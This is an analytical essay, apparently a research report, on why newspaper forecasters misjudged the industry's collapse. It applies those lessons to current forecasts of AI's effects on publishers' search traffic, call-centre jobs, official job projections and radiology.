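Chyi thinks that publishers took the signs too seriously. She and Ori Tenenboim, also of the University of Texas, compared the readership of 51 metropolitan US newspapers, each selling more than 120,000 copies, in 2007, 2011 and 2015. The abstract of their study appears in beSpacific's *Reality Check*. The share of local people who read the newspapers in print fell from 42.7% to 28.8%, while the share who read them online rose from 9.8% to 10%, according to WAN-IFRA (2017), the world association of news publishers. Only the *Washington Post* and the *Austin American-Statesman* had ever reached 20% of local residents online, according to a passage from the study quoted in Crikey's *Have the newspapers made a huge mistake* (2016). So the print readers who left had not moved to their own newspaper's website, and the website had not attracted enough others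 to replace them.

Chyi had earlier blamed publishers for part of this. In 2006 Yahoo News was the top news site in 53 of the 100 largest local markets, and local newspapers' sites led in only 11. That year seven newspaper chains began supplying Yahoo with their articles, and nearly 800 papers eventually joined them. In *Trial and Error* she argues that publishers were giving away their articles, the one thing that might have set them apart, and cutting the printed paper to pay for it.

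Chyi's evidence fits the experience of Schibsted, whose news sites gained readers but earned little. It seems to conflict with Gilbert's finding that six in ten visitors to newspapers' sites did not read the printed paper, but he counted everyone who visited. In another of Chyi's studies, more than a quarter of users lived outside the paper's area, and these new readers were worth almost nothing to local shops.

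A column excerpted in the Benton Institute's *What If the Newspaper Industry Made a Colossal Mistake?* went further and asked whether papers should have stuck to print and saved the hundreds of millions of dollars they spent online. That spending was too small to explain the decline. Even $500 million is about 1% of newspapers' advertising revenue in 2000. The study has no comparison group of papers that ignored the web, so it can't show that doing so would have helped print. It also measured news readership, which was never the source of classified revenue, and its data stop in 2015, before most of the growth in digital subscriptions at the two national papers. The economist Matthew Gentzkow, whose work Chyi discusses, found that the *Washington Post*'s site did take some readers from the paper, though not many.

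Chyi's argument is strongest for the years after 2008, when some insiders, having discounted the signs for a decade, overreacted to them. In her study of newspapers' coverage of their own troubles, more than a quarter of the stories used words like "dying" or "perish". By 2012 a third of US newspapers could imagine giving up their print edition, and the *Times-Picayune*'s retreat from daily printing suggests that the fear could do damage.

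### Shareholders, greed and Edge's case

Shareholder pressure explains newspapers' cuts better than it explains why insiders discounted the signs. In *Newspapers missed chances to slow their decline*, Bennett reports John Morton's argument that corporate owners demanded margins of 20% or more, where families had been content with something closer to 10%. On revenue of $100 million, the difference is $10 million a year that could have gone into reporting or new products. Ridder's publishers did tell him that his demands for profit and for a good internet business conflicted. But in 1999 Wall Street was rewarding newspaper companies for talking about the web, and privately owned groups like MediaNews, which did not face the same shareholder pressure, cut and borrowed as heavily as anyone.

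Edge puts more weight on the industry's profits. Listed newspaper companies had kept making operating profits, so he concluded that commentators had exaggerated the crisis and that corporate greed drove the cuts, according to an academic review by Haught. Edge later made a similar case about British newspapers. Chyi lends some support, citing an average profit margin of 5% for the industry in 2011 against 6% for companies in the S&P 500 share index. If Edge is right, the executives who defended the industry in 2006 deserve more credit than they got.

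Newspaper companies' profit margins fell from 22% in 2005 to 10% or 15% in 2013 while revenue nearly halved, so the industry was making roughly 70% less profit. Companies made even that much by cutting staff, and debt pushed them to cut further, since McClatchy and Lee had to pay interest whether or not their managers were greedy. The Georgia Straight's *Marc Edge's Greatly Exaggerated reveals why the death of newspapers is overstated* points out that Edge's evidence comes from listed companies' accounts. Few of those companies were left by 2022. In *Paper Pusher*, his review of the book, Christopher Waddell warned that anything written about newspapers would be partly out of date on publication. He meant it as a general point, but newspapers have continued to close since.

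### Which explanations survive

| Explanation | As a reason for not foreseeing the loss | As a reason for not acting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Viewtron's failure | Some, until about 1990 | Little |
| Recessions had always ended | Strong from 2002 to 2004, weak after that | Some, because waiting looked cheap |
| Forecasters' interest in optimism | Under 2 points of a 9-point miss in 2007 | Little |
| Small yearly steps | Strong for readers, weak for job ads | Some. Schibsted acted after a sudden loss |
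| Shareholder pressure | Little | Some, though private owners behaved similarly |
| Routine rigidity | None | Strong for websites that copied the paper |
| Nothing would have saved print | None | Strong for sellers, weak for buyers |

Insiders foresaw the direction early, and many can be excused for missing the size of the decline until about the end of 2004, because advertising had recovered after past recessions. Their failure to build an American version of Finn, the Norwegian newspapers' classified-ad site, is also partly excusable, because the country was too big, its newspapers had too many different owners, and Craigslist was free. Those who bought newspapers with borrowed money in 2006 and 2007 have the weakest excuse, because the job-ad figures were public by then. They could have declined to buy at no cost, without a theory of disruption or a new website.

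## What carries over to forecasting AI's effects on knowledge work

Publishers, outsourcing companies, government statisticians and AI companies are now forecasting what AI will do to office work. Many of them earn their living from the trade they describe, as the newspaper insiders did, or from selling what might replace it. Some of their forecasts have numbers and dates, and a few are old enough to check.

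### What publishers expect from search

Many readers reach news websites through Google. Since 2024 Google has placed AI Overviews, summaries written by its own AI, above many search results. A reader who finds the answer there has less reason to visit the source site. A Pew study of more than 68,000 searches by 900 US users found that people clicked a source link in these summaries only 1% of the time, according to Abu-Fadel's *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (2026).

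In late 2025 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at Oxford University, surveyed 280 news leaders in 51 countries. On average they expected to lose 43% of their search traffic over the next three years, and about a fifth expected to lose more than 75%. 38% were confident about journalism's prospects in the coming year, but 53% were confident about their own business. In the earlier Newsroom Barometer, 85% of editors were optimistic, but they were answering only about their own papers. The 15-point gap in the Reuters survey suggests that fewer would have been optimistic about the industry.

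The news leaders expected the decline to slow. Google Search referrals (visits that start from a search result) fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, according to *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) by Chartbeat, which sells traffic-measuring software to publishers. The news leaders forecast a loss of 43% over three years, or about 17% a year, half the 2025 pace. A naive forecast of the same 34% fall each year would have implied a 71% loss.

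So far the naive forecast is closer. Abu-Fadel reports that Chartbeat found search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice as steeply as the year before. If that rate continued, by about January 2027 publishers would have lost the 43% the surveyed executives forecast, two years early. The comparison is rough, because Chartbeat's customers are not the people the institute surveyed. But the executives seem to have made the same mistake as newspaper forecasters, who kept expecting a decline to ease after a bad year.

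Unlike their predecessors, the worriers were ahead of the published figures. Three quarters of the 326 news leaders in the previous year's survey, *Trends and Predictions 2025* (Newman and Cherubini, 2025), were worried about search traffic. That summer the data still looked reassuring. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* relayed an analysis in which search supplied 19% of publishers' traffic in July, up from 15.5% in January 2019. But that figure was a share of traffic, and it included Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, which people see without searching. Chartbeat's later numbers imply that search referrals alone had fallen about 20% in the year to that July. The combined figure hid this decline, as rising ad rates had hidden the earlier decline at newspapers.

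Publishers also acted earlier this time. By late 2023, 48% of major news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for its models. In 2006, by contrast, American newspapers had started supplying their articles to Yahoo. But a site that blocks the crawlers may not appear in AI answers at all.

The effect of the traffic loss on publishers is much less clear. Rijo's *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (2026) reports that search supplied 12% of North American publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21% a year earlier, while overall traffic held steady. Southern's *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (2026) adds that direct visits and clicks between pages of the same site grew. But Flynn and Fischer's *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (2026) shows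 visits to the top US news sites falling 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. That comparison starts from an unusual high, because the US presidential election was in November 2024.

Over two years, small publishers lost 60% of their search referrals and large ones lost 22%, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). A single forecast for "publishers" could therefore be right on average and wrong for most of them, as forecasts for "newspapers" were after the fortunes of the *New York Times* and local papers diverged.

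In August 2026, The Lenfest Institute's *Everyone's bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?* reported a poll of newspaper executives and suggested that many had already been through the worst of the fall and might be too pessimistic about the rest. That is possible, but the NAA's John Sturm was right in early 2010 that the worst was over, and newspaper advertising still kept falling for years.

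### Call centres

At a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described some kinds of job as "totally, totally gone" and gave customer support as his main example. Eleven months later he gave a different account, according to HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*.

The job counts support neither Altman's first forecast nor the view that nothing is happening. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent drop was the steepest.

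The Philippine industry association, meanwhile, reports that its members added about 60,000 full-time staff in 2025, a 4% rise to 1.68 million (Ayeng, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, 2026).

Both reports can be right, because one country's growth is small beside the world total. Suppose the world has 10 million call-centre workers, 1.6 million of them in the Philippines. If the Philippines adds 4%, or 64,000, while the world total falls 3%, or 300,000, the other countries must have lost 364,000 workers, about 4.3% of their staff, and few people in Manila would notice.

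The two reports also count different workers. The Philippine figure covers business-process firms as well as contact centres, so it includes people who keep accounts or process medical records for foreign clients. Revelio Labs found that call centres in middle-income countries had stalled or shrunk since the launch of ChatGPT, while other white-collar work kept growing. The Philippine total could therefore rise even if fewer people answered phones, much as newspapers' property ads hid the loss of job ads until 2006.

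AI may be causing some of the Philippine growth. The decline began in rich countries, and companies there may be moving work abroad as well as automating it. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade between countries when language is less of a barrier. An earlier study, also cited by Fortune, found that an automatic translation feature on eBay raised exports by 17.5%. If AI is helping to move work to the Philippines, the jobs there depend on AI being able to help foreign agents but not replace them. The 60,000 new jobs would then be poor evidence about the next ten years.

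There are already signs of change in outsourcing. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the Philippines' outsourcing revenue is still rising while job growth slows. Jamaica, which does similar work, has lost a third of its outsourcing jobs in two years and has about 40,000 left. Industry leaders there blame low productivity, a shortage of workers and Hurricane Melissa, according to *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). The hurricane came in October 2025, more than a year into the period, so it can explain only part of the loss. If it was the main cause, the jobs should come back as companies repair their offices.

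### What official job projections got wrong

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which has no product to sell, publishes ten-year projections for hundreds of occupations. Its 2008–09 *Occupational Outlook Handbook* projected that jobs for reporters, correspondents and news analysts would grow about 2%, from 67,000 in 2006 to 68,000 in 2016. By 2016 the number had fallen by roughly a quarter, to about 50,000. These figures include broadcasting, but about three fifths of the jobs were in publishing, mostly at newspapers.

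The Bureau would have done slightly better by forecasting no change. It published the projection in late 2007, when newspaper advertising was in its second year of decline and job ads had been falling while employment grew. It saw that mergers and shrinking newsrooms would limit hiring, but expected them to slow growth, not reverse it. The Bureau did not share the NAA's interests but made the same kind of error, which is more evidence that self-interest was not the main problem with the newspaper forecasts.

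The Bureau now considers AI explicitly. In early 2025 it published case studies in which its analysts asked which tasks in an occupation AI could do, then adjusted that occupation's expected share of jobs in each industry. They projected that employment of software developers would grow about 18% between 2023 and 2033, because they expected demand for software to outgrow the time saved, and that employment of insurance claims adjusters would fall about 4%. The adjustments are small because new technology has usually changed employment gradually. But forecasts of newspaper advertising based on economic growth also relied on past ratios, and those ratios failed when employers changed how they advertised.

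The Bureau projects that the number of customer service representatives will fall about 5% between 2024 and 2034, to a little under 2.7 million. Simple AI's *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early* cites a CMP Research count of 2,595,750 frontline customer-contact workers in 2025, already below that level. Simple AI sells software to contact centres and benefits if managers think automation is moving fast. The two counts also may not cover the same people, since the Bureau's projections include the self-employed and some other counts don't. The claim that the workforce hit the forecast nine years early is probably too strong, but the projected decline does look slow.

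### Which newspaper lessons still apply

Newspaper insiders often misjudged where the threat would come from. They debated whether people would read news on a screen, but job, car and property ads paid for much of the reporting, and advertisers could move those ads elsewhere even if readers kept their habits. When a firm sells several services together, it is worth asking whether AI could replace the one that funds the others.

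An imaginary accounting firm makes a profit of $2 million on revenue of $10 million. Routine tax returns bring in $4 million and add only $1 million to its costs, and advice brings in the rest of the revenue. Its partners may be confident that AI can't replace their judgment, and they may be right. But if half of the tax clients start doing their own returns with AI, revenue falls by $2 million and costs fall by perhaps $500,000, so the firm loses three quarters of its profit. It then has to lay off advisers, even though AI hasn't replaced their work.

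Cross-subsidies matter less when customers buy only one thing. An outsourced call centre has no second business for its phone work to subsidise, so its managers should ask whether clients pay by the hour or by the problem solved. If clients pay by the hour and AI halves the time per call, revenue from those calls halves. If they pay by the problem, the company keeps the saving until its competitors cut their prices.

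The job-ad test compared newspaper ads with hiring after the 2001 recession. Using it elsewhere requires a measure of demand that doesn't depend on the trade being tested, and a period in which demand recovers. Revelio Labs avoided the need for a recovery by comparing call-centre employment with other office and administrative employment. In middle-income countries, the two moved together before ChatGPT and then diverged. A weak economy should have hurt both, so a general slump can't easily explain the gap.

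The comparison can't separate AI from anything else that affected only call centres after 2022. For example, companies hired heavily for remote customer service during the pandemic, and some of the later cuts may have reversed that. A count of customer inquiries would be a better measure, since it would show whether people were asking for help as often as before and getting it from fewer agents. Companies have this information but rarely publish it. A comparable figure exists for newspapers because the government began counting job vacancies just in time.

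Agreement among forecasters is less reassuring when they share sources or assumptions. The seven forecasters of newspaper advertising in 2001 agreed closely, and all their forecasts were far too high. Forecasts about AI mostly don't agree that closely. Altman and the Philippine association expected nearly opposite things, and the 43% average in the Reuters Institute's survey covered a wide spread of opinion. That spread is useful information that the average alone leaves out. The Bureau's occupational projections, however, all come from one set of assumptions about the economy and the speed of change, so hundreds of separate numbers could be wrong for the same reason.

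Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs need separate scores for direction and timing, just as forecasts about newspapers did in 1996. Altman's remark has the right direction if the call-centre decline continues, but it was far off as a description of 2025, since roughly 95% of the jobs at the peak still existed more than a year later. The Bureau's projection for customer service also has the right direction, but its date may be too late. Both kinds of error hurt newspapers. Early warnings that seemed to fail made publishers complacent, and later forecasts of a slow decline encouraged buyers to borrow.

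Anyone adjusting for a forecaster's interests first has to work out whether those interests favour predicting a large or small effect. The newspaper trade body, the NAA, wanted advertisers and investors to stay calm. Publishers today are asking Google to change its search page and AI companies to pay for articles, so a large predicted loss helps their case. Outsourcing associations want to reassure clients, workers and governments, while companies that sell AI to call centres want managers to hurry. The newspaper forecasts needed little adjustment, since the NAA's were only slightly more optimistic than those of independent analysts. The publishers' motive is not a good reason to dismiss their forecasts, especially since their traffic has fallen faster than they predicted.

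### Widening a trade body's forecast

A study commissioned by Britain's Association of Online Publishers (AOP) found that organic Google referrals (those from unpaid results) to eight large UK publishing groups fell 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. In July 2026 the association forecast that if this continues, the page views Google delivers will halve by the third quarter of 2027 (Reeves, 2026, *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*).

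The arithmetic is correct, since traffic that falls 7.1% a quarter is down to 47.9% of its starting level after ten quarters. But the association based its ten-quarter forecast on a single quarterly change. One quarter can be unusual for seasonal reasons, and the data were a year old when the forecast appeared.

The newspaper record can be used to add a rough range. A fall of 7.1% a quarter is 25.5% a year. Between 2001 and 2008, the average forecast of newspaper advertising growth missed by 5.9 points a year, and the worst missed by 15.1 points. Those errors were all in one direction, so it is reasonable to assume that an error in the yearly rate would persist rather than cancel out. But the publishers' interest is the opposite of the NAA's, so the range should extend in both directions.

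| Error in the yearly rate | Yearly fall | Traffic lost by Q3 2027 | First quarter below half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15.1 points too gloomy | 10.4% | 24% | Q3 2031 |
| 5.9 points too gloomy | 19.6% | 42% | Q2 2028 |
| None | 25.5% | 52% | Q3 2027 |
| 5.9 points too hopeful | 31.4% | 61% | Q1 2027 |
| 15.1 points too hopeful | 40.6% | 73% | Q3 2026 |

Forecast errors of ordinary size move the date when traffic halves by a few quarters. With the worst error, that date falls somewhere between 2026 and 2031. A publisher could adapt to a 2031 date by replacing search readers slowly, but a 2026 date would mean the loss had already happened. The 40% fall Chartbeat reported for the year to July 2026 is close to the bottom row, although it covers a different and larger group of publishers.

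The outer range has about an 89% chance of containing the result if the next error is no different in kind from the eight past ones. In that case, the next error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the nine, so there is a one in nine chance that it will be the largest. But search traffic may be harder to forecast than newspaper advertising was, and a forecaster who thinks AI is less predictable should use an even wider range.

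### Where the comparison fails

Reporters lost their jobs because newspapers lost advertisers to rivals, not because a machine could write the stories. AI can do part of the work itself, so companies may keep their revenue while cutting jobs. The call-centre operator TP wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and cost-cutting, and the chief executive of TaskUs, another operator, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%, according to Revelio Labs. Those savings could raise profits while the companies employ fewer people.

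This changes which figures are worth watching. In newspapers, advertising revenue fell by about four fifths and jobs by about three quarters, so either figure would eventually have shown the decline. Philippine outsourcing shows that revenue can keep rising after hiring has begun to slow, so an investor could be right to be optimistic about the industry while a worker was right to be worried.

If AI removes a quarter of the agent time in each inquiry, the number of inquiries must grow by a third to keep employment level, because each one takes only three quarters as much time. If AI removes half, inquiries must double. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when demand grows by more than enough to offset the savings, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal when steam engines became more efficient. This may happen with legal advice or software, which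 many people would buy more of at a lower price, but customers have less reason to make more calls about lost parcels.

News publishing faces both threats. The loss of search visitors resembles what happened to newspapers, since a new intermediary stands between the publisher and the reader. But AI can also write articles, an effect that a traffic forecast leaves out. For example, a generative AI tool drafted the trade article by Abu-Fadel that reported the 40% fall in search traffic, and human editors revised it.

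The firms that threatened newspapers mostly did not announce it, and Craigslist seemed in no hurry even to make money. AI companies do forecast their own effects, and they gain from large forecasts because they raise capital and sell subscriptions on the promise that their systems will do a great deal of work. They also know things about coming models that outsiders don't. Their forecasts of what a model will be able to do probably deserve more trust than their forecasts of what employers will do with it, such as Altman's remark about customer support, because they can test their models but have no special knowledge of how employers will act.

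The pace may also differ, and it seems to depend on how many people have to decide to change. Newspapers lost classified ads as thousands of employers, car dealers and estate agents each decided to advertise elsewhere, and total advertising fell 27% in the worst year. Google had to change only its own results page, and publishers' search referrals fell 40% in a year without a recession. Call centres are closer to the newspaper pattern because every client has to redesign its customer service, and call-centre employment has fallen about 5% in nearly three years.

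A fast change leaves less time for the tests to work. Careful readers of the job-ad figures could tell lasting decline from recession about four years after the first big drop, still a year before the wider fall began. A publisher who waited four years for proof about search would lose 87% of those search visits at the present rate. Earlier evidence will be less certain, so people who act on it will have to accept some false alarms.

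### Radiology and the choice of example

Newspapers are a biased example because people choose to study them in hindsight, knowing that they collapsed. Trades that outlive a warning attract far less attention. The remedy is to also look at trades where people predicted a decline that has not come.

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, are the best-known case. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said hospitals should stop training them because software would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more radiologists, according to Fortune.

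Hinton made two claims that should be scored separately. The first was about what software would be able to do, and AI did become good at finding many specific conditions on scans. The second was about how many people hospitals should train, and following his advice would have left the country short of doctors. He was an outsider to medicine, and his knowledge of neural networks helped him much more with the first claim than the second.

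The newspaper lessons help explain why he was wrong about jobs. Insurers in the United States pay a doctor to interpret a scan, so the revenue still goes to the radiologist even when software does some of the reading, and a rival can't take that payment without a medical licence. Radiologists also advise other doctors on which scan to order, decide how to perform it and carry out procedures, so faster reading frees time for other work. Doctors have also ordered more scans as scanning has become quicker and the population has aged. Newspapers had no such protection, because nobody needed a licence to list a job and employers had no reason to run more print ads once listing online was free.

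Forecasters can check for these conditions in other professions. A legally required licence or signature can keep the money with the human even after a machine can do the task, but such rules can change. If insurers began paying for scans that software had read without a doctor, radiology would look more like classified advertising than it does now. Forecasters could learn little about whether that will happen from a rise in the number of radiologists, because hospitals hire based on current payment rules.

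Radiology's first decade hasn't settled the matter either. Newspapers' total advertising revenue set a record in 2005, nine years after the NAA's Tony Marsella warned that they could lose much of their classified advertising.
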